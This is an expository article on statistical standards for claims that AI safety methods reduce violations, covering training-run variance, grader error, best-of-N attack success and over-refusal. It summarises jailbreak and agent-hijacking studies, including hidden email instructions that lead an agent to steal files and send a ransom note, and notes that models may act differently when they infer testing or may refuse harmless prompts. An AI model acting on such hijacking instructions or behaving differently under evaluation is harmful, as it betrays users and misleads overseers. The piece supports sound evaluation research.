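# Statistical standards for claims that a learning method is safe

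## What it means to claim that a learning method is safe

A learning method is a procedure for making a computer model from data. Developers build the language models behind chatbots in several stages. They first pretrain a model by having it predict the next word across a very large body of text. They then post-train it on examples of the answers they want, including refusals of harmful requests. Safety researchers propose changes at every stage, such as removing dangerous material from the text, adding refusal examples, or placing a filter between the finished model and its users. As evidence that a change helps, they usually give test prompts to a model with the change and a model without it, and compare how often each one breaks a safety rule.

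A violation is one output, action or episode that breaks a safety rule stated in advance. An episode is one complete attempt at a task, the natural unit for a robot or game-playing program. The violation rate is the share of outputs, actions or episodes that are violations, under stated inputs and settings.

In a hypothetical example, a developer compares a new safety training method with its current one. It trains one model with each method, gives both models the same 1,000 harmful prompts, collects one answer per prompt from each model, and uses a third model to classify which answers are violations. The model trained with the current method produces 80 violations, and the model trained with the new method produces 50. The developer announces that its new method cuts violations from 8 to 5 percent.

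Readers could take that announcement in at least four ways, and the two counts support them to very different degrees.

### The method and the checkpoint

A training run is one complete execution of a training procedure. Pretraining starts with random values for the model's weights, the numbers that determine its outputs, and adjusts them gradually using training examples in random order. A seed is a number that fixes these random choices. Two runs with training seeds 42 and 43 use the examples in different orders and end with different weights. A checkpoint is one particular trained model with its weights fixed.

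In *Crossing the Validation Crisis*, Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026) write training as g = F(D, ξ), where F is the method, D the training data, ξ the random choices and g the resulting checkpoint. Anyone with access to a checkpoint can estimate its violation rate, r(g). A method's violation rate is an average, so a claim about it has to specify what the average runs over. Eve and colleagues, who measure prediction error, average over the random choices and over training sets of the same size from the same source. They also count tuning and checkpoint selection as part of the method. So if a developer trains five models and keeps the safest, the method includes all five training runs and the selection, and a fair comparison also trains five models with the old method and keeps the safest.

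The distinction between a learning method and a single model it produces is older than chatbots. *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms* (Dietterich, 1998) examined five tests for deciding whether one learning algorithm outperforms another and found that two widely used ones can have a high probability of detecting a difference where none exists. Most research on BERT, an early language model from Google, had used the one published copy, so it was unclear whether the findings held for the training procedure or only for that copy. In *The MultiBERTs* (2021), Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues trained 25 new copies.

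Safety research has the same habit. According to Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, studies test a single checkpoint and then credit its data and safety training with the pattern of jailbreaks that work on it. (A jailbreak is a prompt that someone has written to get round a model's safety training.)

### Four kinds of claim

The most modest reading of the developer's announcement is a checkpoint claim, which says that one checkpoint violates less often than another on a stated test. Supporting it requires comparing those two models with enough prompts and answers to rule out luck. Eve and colleagues note that comparing fixed models may be enough for someone deciding what to deploy. A company that will release one of these two checkpoints is in that position.

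But the announcement credits the new *method*, so it makes a method claim: training with the method lowers the violation rate on average over repeated training runs. This claim matters to other developers because they will run the method themselves and get their own checkpoints. Supporting it requires several training runs of each method. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), frankly describes how researchers slip from the first claim to the second. Its experiments had all taken the form "recipe A scored x, recipe B scored y, so B is worse", which relies on the unchecked assumption that a second run of A would score x again.

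A claim that a learning method is safe can be true when the same claim about one of its checkpoints is false, and vice versa. A method with an average failure rate of 5 percent may occasionally produce a checkpoint with a rate of 9 percent, and a method with no effect will produce a better checkpoint than the baseline about half the time.

A bound claim is a claim that the violation rate on stated inputs is below a stated number, for instance below 1 in 100,000 on requests for help with weapons. Improvement over an older model is poor evidence for this, since both models may be far above the acceptable rate. The number of trials matters most. A model that violates once in 100,000 answers would average 0.01 violations in a test of 1,000 prompts, so finding no violations would hardly distinguish it from a model ten times worse.

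A claim about use is a claim that the violation rate stays below a stated number when people use the system. Users write prompts that no test author thought of, and some try again after a refusal. The model may also behave differently when it infers that someone is testing it. A larger test of the same kind doesn't remove these differences between testing and use, so the claim needs evidence about use, or a good argument that the test resembles it.

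### Where chance enters

*Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier, Delaunay et al., 2021) treats a benchmark score as one draw of a random variable, so repeating the same experiment would give a different number. Chance, or something that looks like it, affects a safety test at four layers.

The first is the training run. Bouthillier and colleagues varied the sources of randomness in training one at a time, including the initial weights, the order of the examples and the sample of training data. The results varied by about as much as the improvements that successive papers had announced. Safety scores vary too. In the most extreme case observed in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025), the same model and data gave a harmfulness score of 0.73 or 0.82 depending on the training seed.

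The counts also depend on which 1,000 prompts the developer used to represent the much larger set it could have chosen from. *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a guide from the AI developer Anthropic, calls this the "luck of the draw". Whether it matters depends on whether the claim is about those prompts alone or about the larger set. *New Report*, published by the US standards institute NIST in February 2026, separates performance on a benchmark's fixed questions from performance on the wider universe of similar questions, and notes that two models may differ significantly on the first but not on the second.

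Related prompts increase this uncertainty. Fifty harmful requests, each phrased twenty ways, make 1,000 prompts but usually provide much less information than 1,000 unrelated ones. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) found that accounting for such groups tripled the estimated uncertainty on one reading test.

Random sampling adds variation to a model's outputs even when the model and the prompts stay fixed. A language model computes probabilities for the next piece of text, then draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks less likely options. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) tested four models on 876 harmful prompts, using five sampling seeds at each temperature. At temperature 1.0, the label (refusal, partial help or compliance) varied across the five seeds for between 12 and 24 percent of the prompts, depending on the model. Some labels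 changed even at temperature zero, where the model always picks the most likely option. Larsen attributes this to small numerical differences in the hardware and to inconsistent grading.

Asking for several answers per prompt reduces this part of the noise. In Miller's example, the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. A second answer to every question cuts the variance of the score by a third, but no number of extra answers can cut it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) divides the variance the same way, into data variance and prediction variance.

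The last layer is the grader, the person or model that decides whether an output is a violation. Larsen's two graders, both language models, disagreed on about one answer in nine. Grader error is partly random but often systematic, and a bigger test does not reduce the systematic part. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that a grader that makes both false alarms and misses overstates low rates and understates high ones, and they warn that a reported gain may come from grading errors alone.

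That could happen in the developer's test. Suppose both models really committed 40 violations and the grader caught all of them, but it also flagged 40 harmless answers from the old model and 10 from the new one, perhaps because the old model's refusals repeat more of the request. The counts would then be 80 and 50. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), the attack that looked most successful was the least successful after a correction for the grader's false alarms.

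With the grader set aside, the other layers combine in a simple way. Eve and colleagues split the variance of a score into two terms:

variance of the observed rate = evaluation noise + variance of the true rate between training runs

Evaluation noise comes from the choice of prompts and the sampling of answers, and a larger test reduces it. Variation between training runs stays the same however large the test is, and one run per method gives no estimate of it.

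### The statistical vocabulary

The standard deviation describes how far individual results typically lie from their average, and the variance is its square. Five training runs with violation rates of 4, 4, 5, 6 and 6 percent have an average of 5 percent and a standard deviation of 1 percentage point.

The standard error is the standard deviation of an estimate, or how far the estimate would typically be from the true value if someone repeated the study many times. For a violation rate p measured on n unrelated prompts, with one answer each, Miller gives the standard error as √(p(1 − p)/n). A model that commits 40 violations on 400 prompts has a rate of 10 percent and a standard error of 1.5 percentage points. Halving the standard error takes four times as many prompts.

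A confidence interval is a range computed so that, over repeated studies, it contains the true value a stated share of the time. The usual 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate, which here gives a range of 7.1 to 12.9 percent. The 95 percent describes how the procedure performs over many studies, not the chance that the true rate lies in this particular range. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) lists confusing the two among 25 common misinterpretations. People with statistical training make such mistakes too, according to *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026), a review of 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants.

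A significance test produces a P value, which is the probability of a discrepancy at least as large as the one observed if there were no real difference and every other assumption behind the calculation were true. By convention, researchers call a result significant when P is 0.05 or less. Greenland and colleagues give an example of two trials that both find a difference of 3. P is 0.13 in the trial with a standard error of 2 and 0.003 in the trial with a standard error of 1. P therefore depends on both the precision of a study and the size of the effect, and a large P value does not prove that two methods are equally safe.

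Power is the probability that a study detects a difference of a stated size if that difference exists. Researchers often aim for 80 percent. Greenland and colleagues calculate that even two studies with that power will both detect a real effect as significant at most 64 percent of the time.

All of these numbers depend on what "repeated" means. The standard error of 1.5 points above accounts for new prompts and new answers from the same checkpoint, but not for a new training run. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* reports a corresponding margin of 3.4 points either way for a 1,000-question benchmark, and found roughly twice as much variation between its own training runs. An interval computed from prompts alone can therefore be much too narrow for a claim about the method, even when it is correct for a claim about the checkpoint.

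### What the announcement leaves open

A sceptical reader who knows only that violations fell from 8 to 5 percent, on 1,000 prompts and with one training run for each method, cannot yet tell:

- whether a second run of either method would land near the same rate, and so whether the credit belongs to the method or to the seed;
- whether the choice of prompts and a single answer to each could produce a gap of 30 violations by luck;
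- how many of the new model's 50 violations came on prompts that also broke the old model;
- whether the prompts are unrelated or variants of a few dozen requests, and whether the developer looked at them while tuning the new method;
- how often the grader errs, and whether it errs equally on both models' answers;
- how many other methods, seeds and tests the developer tried before it chose this result to publish (Greenland and colleagues stress that such selection can make a P value small when there is no effect);
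- whether the new model also refuses more harmless requests, since a model that refuses everything would score zero;
- how serious the remaining 50 violations are, and what the rate would be among real users, some of whom will ask more than once.

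## Fixing what counts as a violation, on which inputs and with how many attempts

The developer in the example got its 80 and 50 violations by collecting one answer to each of 1,000 prompts. A stricter rule, other prompts or ten answers to each prompt would have changed both counts, and the new method might not have had the lower one. Evaluators therefore must first decide which quantity the test result should estimate. Statisticians call this quantity the estimand.

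Much of the evidence on safety methods consists of attack success rates. An attack is any technique for getting a model to comply with a harmful request, such as rewording the request or adding text to it. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) points out that the rate is the share of *goals*, the underlying harmful requests, that the attacker achieves, and not, as the name suggests, the share of attacks that succeed. If an attacker tries one request 100 times and gets a single harmful answer, the violation rate over those attempts is 1 percent, but many studies would record a success for that request.

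### What defines the rate

Chouldechova and colleagues borrow their framework from measurement theory in the social sciences. In it, four choices define an attack success rate:

- The success criterion is the rule for which outputs are violations. It is an ideal standard, such as an expert's ruling under a written policy, and the grader only approximates it.
- The goal distribution is the population of harmful requests that the claim is about. The test prompts stand in for it.
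- The conditions cover what the attacker knows and can spend, and how the model is set up.
- The aggregation rule turns the results of several attempts at one goal into a single success or failure.

If s is the success criterion and D is the goal distribution, the one-attempt rate is the probability that a model's answer to a prompt drawn from D meets s. The best-of-K rate is the probability that at least one of K answers to the same prompt meets s. Both are called "attack success rate".

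On this account, two rates are worth comparing if they meet two requirements. The first is conceptual coherence, meaning that the estimands are comparable. A medical trial that compared three-year survival under the old treatment with two-year survival under the new one would fail this requirement, however many patients it enrolled. The second is measurement validity, meaning that the test measures the intended estimand. Confidence intervals don't help meet either requirement, because they only describe the effects of chance.

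A good criterion for violations must be relevant to safety as well as precise. An evaluator could define a violation as any answer containing the word "hibiscus", which is precise but has nothing to do with safety.

### The rule and the prompts

Early jailbreak studies often counted an attack as successful if the answer contained no refusal phrase such as "I cannot help". In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) compared this rule with a rubric that also measures how specific and convincing the answer is. They ran each of eight attacks on three small open models, with 50 harmful requests per model. Translating the requests into less common languages was the most successful attack by the phrase rule (144 of 150 cases) and the least successful by the rubric (4 of 150). The researchers read the 50 final answers from one of the models and found that 31 merely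 translated the request back into English.

For agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools, the rule also has to cover actions. The grading instructions in *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a benchmark for such agents, require evidence that the agent broke a policy or caused harm, along with the step where it happened. They allow the label "ambiguous" when the evidence is insufficient. An evaluator who uses such a label should decide beforehand how to count ambiguous cases, since treating them as violations or as non-violations can change the result.

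A single rate also mixes violations of very different severity. The *Technical Blog* of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) describes tests of hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as an email. The attacks tried to make the agent carry out one of five tasks, and succeeded 57 percent of the time on average. One task was to send an innocuous email to a stranger, while another was to steal the user's five largest files, delete the originals and send a ransom note. A method that prevented only the innocuous emails would lower the average without preventing any of the serious attacks.

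The prompts can also be invalid. Chouldechova and colleagues reread ten prompts that an earlier study had labelled as violations of OpenAI's policy on political activities, a category in which that study had reported attack success above 80 percent. They found that complying would clearly violate the policy for one prompt, would be borderline for seven and would be clearly acceptable for two. Many of the prompts asked whether the model *could* do something forbidden rather than asking it to do so. On prompts like these, a new training method could improve its measured safety by making the model refuse harmless questions.

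### One attempt against the best of many

If each attempt has the same chance p of producing a violation, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one violation in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^K

A chance of 1 percent per attempt becomes about 63 percent over 100 attempts.

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 392 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 32% |
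| 1% | 10% | 63% | 98% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% | nearly 100% |

A model with a 1 percent chance of a violation on each independent attempt has a 63 percent chance of at least one violation in 100 attempts. A model with a 5 percent chance per attempt has a 40 percent chance of at least one violation in ten attempts, so it looks safer if it is tested only ten times. Rates measured with different numbers of attempts are therefore not comparable.

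The 392 comes from a real comparison. An attack that varies the model's sampling settings was reported to succeed on 89 percent of requests, against 31 percent for a well-known rival. By Chouldechova and colleagues' reconstruction, the new attack sampled eight answers under each of 49 settings and picked the most promising of the 392. The rival got only one answer per request, so we can't tell from the published figures which attack is better.

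To find out how much the settings contributed, they repeated the experiment with the same 100 harmful prompts on two sizes of Llama 2, an older open model from Meta, drawing 49 answers to every prompt under each setting. For the larger model, the one-attempt rate stayed around 20 percent under nearly all settings and changed only at the highest temperatures, while the best-of-49 rate rose steadily with temperature. (The smaller model's one-attempt rate rose more noticeably.) A higher temperature made many prompts less likely to succeed, but it raised others from practically zero to a small chance, and 49 attempts are enough for many of those to succeed at least once.

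Changing the number of attempts per prompt could also reverse the developer's result. Suppose its old model always violates on 80 of the 1,000 prompts and never on the rest, while its new model has a 5 percent chance of violating on each attempt at any prompt. With one attempt per prompt, the expected number of prompts with at least one violation is 80 for the old model and 50 for the new one. With ten attempts, it is still 80 for the old model but about 401 for the new one.

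Simply repeating a request is a surprisingly strong attack. In a second experiment, Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unmodified requests to the smaller Llama 2 model 50 times each at a very high temperature, and succeeded at least once on 83 percent of them. The study that had supplied the requests reported 88 percent for its best jailbreak on that model and less than 60 percent for most others, each with about 50 attempts. The two studies used different graders, so the figures are only roughly comparable. A high temperature isn't essential. Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 their 50 requests 100 times each at an ordinary temperature of 0.8. Under their rubric, one answer per request had produced no violations, but 100 answers produced at least one violation on half the requests. An informal reading by hand put that share at about 42 percent. A claim that a defence withstands a more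 elaborate attack therefore needs a baseline in which the unmodified request is repeated for the same number of attempts.

### Why attempts are rarely independent

The formula shows that test budgets matter, but it is a poor way to convert one budget into another because it assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. In practice, some requests are far easier than others.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports a test in which an automated attacker made 200 hijacking attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios. Against an earlier model, Claude Opus 5 with its reasoning mode on, 2.68 percent of all attempts succeeded. If every attempt had had that chance, the attacker should have broken practically all 40 scenarios, but it broke 27. In the government tests of hijacking, CAISI repeated each of the five attacks 25 times, and the average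 success rate rose from 57 to 80 percent, while the same assumption predicts almost 100 percent.

Differences between prompts make the formula overstate the risk from repetition. But it can understate the risk from an attacker who learns from each attempt, because their chance of success may rise as they go. Real attackers may also be caught after a few tries. The right number of attempts therefore depends on the claim. One may be enough for a claim about accidental violations by ordinary users, but not for a claim about a determined attacker who can retry easily.

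Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, replace the single chance p with a distribution across prompts. Under their statistical model, the share of prompts on which all N attempts fail shrinks roughly in proportion to N^−α for large N, where α depends on how many prompts have a success chance near zero. Using 100 attempts per prompt, they predicted success rates at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a naive baseline. However, α must be fitted again if the attack, language model, grader or prompts change.

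Rankings can also change with the number of attempts. On GPT-4.1-mini, Feng and colleagues found that one attack trailed another at one attempt but led at 15. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests on the open model Vicuna, an attack that rewrites the request had a success rate of 64 percent, against 32 percent for one that wraps the request in a fictional story. When the researchers limited both to five candidate answers, the story attack led by 66 to 16 percent. That change also cut the rewriting attack from five parallel searches to one, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal. The researchers advise publishing the success rate as a curve over the number of attempts, so that readers can see where one attack overtakes another.

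### What the two sides must share

Any difference between the two tests other than the method itself, such as the number of attempts or the temperature, could also explain the result. Even when the number of answers is equal, the effort behind the attacks may not be, since some use a second model to write prompts or do lengthy calculations before sending anything.

The system prompt, the instructions that a developer puts before the user's message, can change which of two models appears safer. Anthropic tested its models on harmful requests in seven languages. Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 gave harmful answers to 5.33 percent of the requests and Opus 5 to 3.66 percent. With the system prompts of Anthropic's consumer app, the rates were 0.47 and 1.46 percent. Both results are valid for the conditions tested. A developer who changes the training and the system prompt together can't conclude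 that the training caused an improvement.

Settings also change without anyone noticing. Anthropic discloses that earlier hijacking results labelled "without thinking" came from models that were using their reasoning mode, because a software default had changed.

HarmBench, which introduced a widely used set of harmful requests, found that measured attack success falls as models produce longer outputs, and recommended a standard length. Chouldechova and colleagues suspect that the drop comes from grading errors, since extra text at the end of a harmful answer rarely makes it harmless. Using the same length limit for both models in a comparison is still sensible, but it doesn't guarantee that the grader is equally accurate on both.

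An attack's success also depends on what the attacker knows about the model. When CAISI and its British counterpart developed hijacking attacks specifically for an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the success rate rose from 11 percent for the best existing attack to 81 percent, on tasks they had not used for development. Comparing two models on identical attacks can therefore be unfair, especially when the attacks were collected on the older model. A fairer comparison gives the attacker the same amount of time and the same access for each model.

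A stronger attacker can even reverse the ranking of two models. In Anthropic's coding scenarios, the original attacker succeeded in 9.26 percent of attempts against Fable 5.1 and 2.68 percent against Opus 5. A version of the attacker trained for longer succeeded in 56.87 percent against Fable 5.1 and 90.93 percent against Opus 5. However, Anthropic's safeguards passed most of the requests meant for Fable 5.1 to an older model, Opus 4.8, and every successful attack counted against Fable 5.1 was on an answer from Opus 4.8. The Fable 5.1 figures therefore measure the whole system as it ran, and are poor evidence of how Fable 5.1's own training affected its resistance.

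### Refusals that pass for safety

Two tests can match in all these respects and still give good scores to a model that refuses most harmless prompts. *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) compares several defences, one of which held attack success to 5.46 percent but also refused 75.96 percent of harmless prompts on average.

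One remedy is a score that counts both kinds of error. *SLIM* (2026), a study of ways to merge models, uses

balanced score = (R_h + 100 − R_b) / 2

where R_h is the percentage of harmful prompts refused and R_b the percentage of benign prompts refused. A model that refuses everything scores 50, and so does one that refuses nothing. The equal weights are a choice, however, and few people would accept one more answer about weapons in exchange for one fewer needless refusal about cookery. Publishing the two rates separately leaves that judgement to the reader.

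The refusal rate on benign prompts and the compliance rate on harmful ones cannot substitute for each other. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found almost no correlation between them across 21 models (r = −0.032). One model refused 40.7 percent of benign prompts and still complied with 11.7 percent of harmful ones. The weak correlation doesn't rule out that safety training makes models less useful, since the models differed in many other ways. *SafeSearch* (2025) gives more direct evidence by comparing training methods. It trained search agents with rewards for both safety and helpfulness, and without the helpfulness reward the refusal rate on 300 benign prompts more than doubled.

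Over-refusal needs as careful a definition as violations do. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) counts partial refusals as well as full ones, and found that defences refused more often on XSTest, a set of safe prompts written to sound risky, than on ordinary user queries. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) notes that most such test sets treat each prompt separately, so they can't show whether a harmless rephrasing would turn an answer into a refusal. In *SafeSearch*, some of the answers labelled as refusals offered the user a safe and useful alternative.

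In Anthropic's system prompt comparison, harmful answers from Fable 5.1 fell from 5.33 to 0.47 percent, while refusals of benign requests rose from zero to 0.34 percent. Mass refusal therefore can't explain the improvement, at least on those prompts.

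## How many training runs a comparison needs in reinforcement learning

A method claim is about an average over training runs, so anyone who wants to support one has to decide how many runs to do. Reinforcement learning researchers have argued about this number since at least 2017. They mostly measured reward rather than safety, but the same statistics apply to a violation rate that varies from run to run.

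In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions in an environment, such as a video game or a simulated robot body, and receives numerical rewards. Training adjusts its policy, the rule it uses to choose actions, so that it collects more reward.

Runs diverge easily because the agent generates its own training data. Two runs of an image classifier learn from the same pictures, but an agent that finds a reward early gathers different experience from one that misses it. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues trained 1,000 agents with one algorithm on Mountain Car, a task in which an underpowered car has to get up a hill (*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, 2023). Most agents ended with a score of about −450, but some reached about −250. The average, about −425, does not show that there are two groups.

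### Ten runs of one algorithm

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained an established algorithm, TRPO, ten times on a simulated running robot called HalfCheetah, changing only the training seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and compared the average learning curves. A t-test, which measures the gap between two averages relative to the spread within each group, gave a P value of 0.0016. If the two curves had been labeled as different algorithms, most readers would have concluded that one was clearly better.

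The experiment shows that this can happen, but not how often. Henderson and colleagues don't say how they chose the split, and there are 126 ways to divide ten runs into two groups of five, some of which give a much more striking difference than others.

Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, estimated how often statistical tests give false alarms. They took 42 runs of one algorithm, repeatedly drew two groups at random and tested for a difference between them. Because both groups came from the same algorithm, any difference a test detected was a false alarm. With five runs per group and a nominal error rate of 5 percent, Welch's t-test, which allows the groups to have different spreads, gave false alarms slightly more than 5 percent of the time, and a bootstrap test gave them about 10 percent of the time. The bootstrap draws new samples, with replacement, from the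 observed runs and uses the variation among their averages to estimate the uncertainty, so it works badly with only five runs. They recommend Welch's test and advise against the bootstrap with fewer than 20 runs.

An honest comparison of five runs with five, using Welch's test, therefore produces false alarms only a little too often. Published comparisons were often worse. Henderson and colleagues found that few papers tested for significance, and that it was not uncommon to average fewer than five runs or report only the best few of a larger number.

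### A power calculation

Even an honest comparison with few runs often misses a real difference. Colas and colleagues compared two versions of an algorithm whose average scores differed by 1,382 points in a pilot study, with standard deviations of 1,341 and 990. They calculated that a study would miss a difference of that size 51 percent of the time with five runs per version and 19 percent of the time with ten. They then ran each version ten times and found a significant difference (P = 0.0037).

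The same calculation works for violation rates. Suppose that the rates measured in repeated training runs have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and that a new method truly lowers the average by 3 points, for example from 8 to 5 percent. For a two-sided test at the 0.05 level with 80 percent power, the number of runs per method is roughly

n ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2² / 3² ≈ 7

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. The formula treats the standard deviation as known, but the researcher has to estimate it from the same few runs. Allowing for that raises the requirement to about eight runs per method, or sixteen in total. The power is about 55 percent with five runs per method and about 29 percent with three.

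The required number of runs grows with the square of the standard deviation and shrinks with the square of the true difference between the methods. Each method would need about 29 runs if the standard deviation were 4 points instead of 2, or if the true difference were 1.5 points instead of 3. Adding test prompts reduces only the part of the standard deviation that comes from evaluation noise.

Low power also distorts the results that do reach significance. With three runs per method and an estimated standard deviation of 2 points, a difference has to reach about 4.5 points to be significant. A true improvement of 3 points would then be significant only when chance inflated the measured difference by at least half.

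The least reliable input to any power calculation is the standard deviation. Small pilot studies underestimate it on average, sometimes badly. In one example from Colas and colleagues, a comparison that needed 17 runs per algorithm appeared to need only seven, because a five-run pilot had underestimated the standard deviation. They advise a pilot of at least 20 runs, and then more runs than the calculation indicates. A developer who can't run a pilot that large can instead take a standard deviation from similar published experiments and round it up generously.

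Pairing runs can reduce the number a comparison needs. Patterson and colleagues suggest giving the environment its own seed, separate from the agent's, and using the same environment seeds for both algorithms. If a difficult starting position lowers both agents' scores, subtracting one score from the other removes most of that shared effect, so a paired test can detect a smaller improvement with the same number of runs.

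### Few runs on many games

Training runs can take a lot of computing time. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) cites an estimate that five runs on each of more than 50 Atari games take over 1,000 days on one graphics processor. Using five or fewer runs became common after the first deep learning successes on these games.

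Agarwal and colleagues studied the effect of using few training runs on Atari 100k, a benchmark that gives an agent two to three hours of play on each of 26 games. Most earlier papers had used three or five runs per game. The researchers trained five published algorithms 100 times on every game, then drew small sets of these runs to see what a typical paper might have reported. Papers usually summarized results by the median score across games, which took 50 to 100 runs per game to estimate precisely. One published ranking of two algorithms was probably reversed.

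Some differences in scoring also mattered more than the differences between algorithms. An algorithm named CURL had appeared to beat an older one, DER, but CURL's score involved taking a maximum over evaluations. When DER was scored the same way, it did far better than CURL.

Since most laboratories can't do 100 runs, Agarwal and colleagues proposed three tools for making better use of a few. One is the stratified bootstrap, which resamples runs separately within each game, keeping the number of runs per game the same, and then recomputes the overall score. Repeating this thousands of times gives a distribution of scores, and the middle 95 percent is the confidence interval. The bootstrap performed poorly in tests by Colas and colleagues with five runs on a single task, but pooling the games gives it far more data. On Atari 100k, the intervals worked well with ten runs per game but were too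 narrow with three.

Another option is the performance profile, a curve showing what share of all runs scored above each value, so that the bad runs stay visible.

The third tool is the interquartile mean. It pools the scores from all runs and games, discards the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. One extremely high score cannot dominate it, as it can an ordinary mean. It also needs far fewer runs than the median to detect a given improvement.

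### Why the interquartile mean misleads about safety

Take ten invented runs of one algorithm, with scores of 60, 70, 97, 97, 98, 98, 99, 99, 100 and 100 percent. The ordinary mean is 91.8. Dropping the two lowest and the two highest scores leaves an average of 98. (A quarter of ten is two and a half, but giving the next run at each end half weight also produces 98.)

If the scores are shares of game levels completed, 98 is a useful summary because it describes what the algorithm achieves when training works. Someone who needs one good player can see that two runs failed, throw those agents away and train again, using some more computing time.

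Suppose the scores are shares of episodes *without* a violation. The violation rates are then 40, 30, 3, 3, 2, 2, 1, 1, 0 and 0 percent. Their mean is 8.2 percent and their interquartile mean is 2 percent. The two worst runs account for 85 percent of all violations, and the interquartile mean ignores both. A rival method with a violation rate of 3 percent in every run would look worse by this measure, despite committing less than half as many violations on average.

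A developer can discard unsafe agents, as it would bad players, only if its tests reveal which agents are unsafe. The comparison is then fair only if the rival's agents get the same screening.

Patterson and colleagues saw rare catastrophic failures of DQN, a standard algorithm, in nearly every environment they tried. In Cliff World, a small share of agents learned to jump off the cliff immediately in every episode. In Puddle World, about 5 percent of runs ended very badly, so a researcher who does ten runs has about a 60 percent chance of seeing none of these failures. That researcher would then overestimate the average performance and underestimate the spread. In Puddle World, about 20 runs were enough for accurate bootstrap intervals, and about 30 for a good estimate of the mean.

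Agarwal and colleagues designed the interquartile mean for collections of games, some of which are trivially easy and others nearly impossible. Patterson and colleagues agree that it suits such collections, but they object to choosing it for the runs of a single task just because it gives a narrower interval.

### Measuring the bad runs

Some measures include the runs that the interquartile mean leaves out. Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, proposed measuring dispersion, the width of the middle half of the results, and risk, the average of the worst results. They call the risk measure conditional value at risk, a term from finance. In the ten invented runs, the worst fifth have violation rates of 40 and 30 percent, so the conditional value at risk is their average, 35 percent.

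They apply these measures within one training run, across training runs, and across repeated episodes of a finished policy. In their experiments with five algorithms on simulated robots, with 30 runs per task, SAC and TD3 had the best median reward, but their finished policies were relatively unreliable across episodes. Choosing an algorithm by its typical reward can therefore mean choosing a less predictable one.

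Patterson and colleagues recommend tolerance intervals for describing the spread between runs. A tolerance interval is a range that, with stated confidence, contains at least a stated share of all the runs an algorithm could produce. As the number of runs grows, it approaches the true spread, whereas a confidence interval for the average shrinks towards a single point. The tolerance interval is therefore more useful to a developer who plans to train only once, because it indicates how that one run might turn out.

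Tolerance intervals need many runs if the researcher assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution. Covering 90 percent of runs with 95 percent confidence takes at least 46 runs, and even then the interval must extend from the best run to the worst. If only the unsafe end matters, 29 runs are enough to use the highest observed violation rate as the limit, so five runs are far too few, even if all five are safe.

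### Unequal tuning and the best run

More runs do not make a comparison fair if one method was better tuned or implemented than the other. Learning algorithms have hyperparameters, settings that a person chooses before training, such as the size of the neural network or of each learning step. When Henderson and colleagues changed the network size for PPO, another common algorithm, its average score on HalfCheetah fell from 2,201 to −1,180. Scores also varied with the code used, as three published implementations of TRPO with the same network size averaged 1,939, 834 and 205 on that task.

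Researchers usually know their own method best and spend the most time tuning it. If the older method runs with settings chosen for another task, the comparison partly measures the difference in tuning effort. Patterson and colleagues found an example when they repeated a well-known comparison of SAC with an older algorithm, DDPG, on HalfCheetah, using 30 runs instead of the original five. At first SAC scored lower than published. When they added a phase of random exploration that was in the code but not in the paper, SAC's average came close to the published one. With better settings for DDPG, and no exploration phase for either algorithm, DDPG did about as well as SAC and probably better.

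Keeping only the best five of the 30 seeds gave the closest match to the published curves. This doesn't prove that the original researchers selected their runs, because the curves showed the range from the worst run to the best, and five runs tend to give a narrower range than 30.

If violation rates across runs are normally distributed with a mean of 8 percent and a standard deviation of 2 points, the lowest of ten runs will be about 5 percent on average. A developer could therefore train ten models with a new method that has no effect, compare the best one with a typical model from the old method, and expect to see violations fall by about 3 points.

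Trying ten equally good hyperparameter settings, with one run each, has the same effect. Patterson and colleagues call this maximization bias. The usual remedy is to search for good settings, then discard those results and evaluate the best-scoring settings with new seeds. This removes the bias from the estimate for the chosen settings, although another search might have chosen different ones. Researchers should also try the same number of settings for both methods. If they try six values of a single hyperparameter for one method, they can try three values of one hyperparameter combined with two of another for the other method.

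### A hundred runs, or a different question

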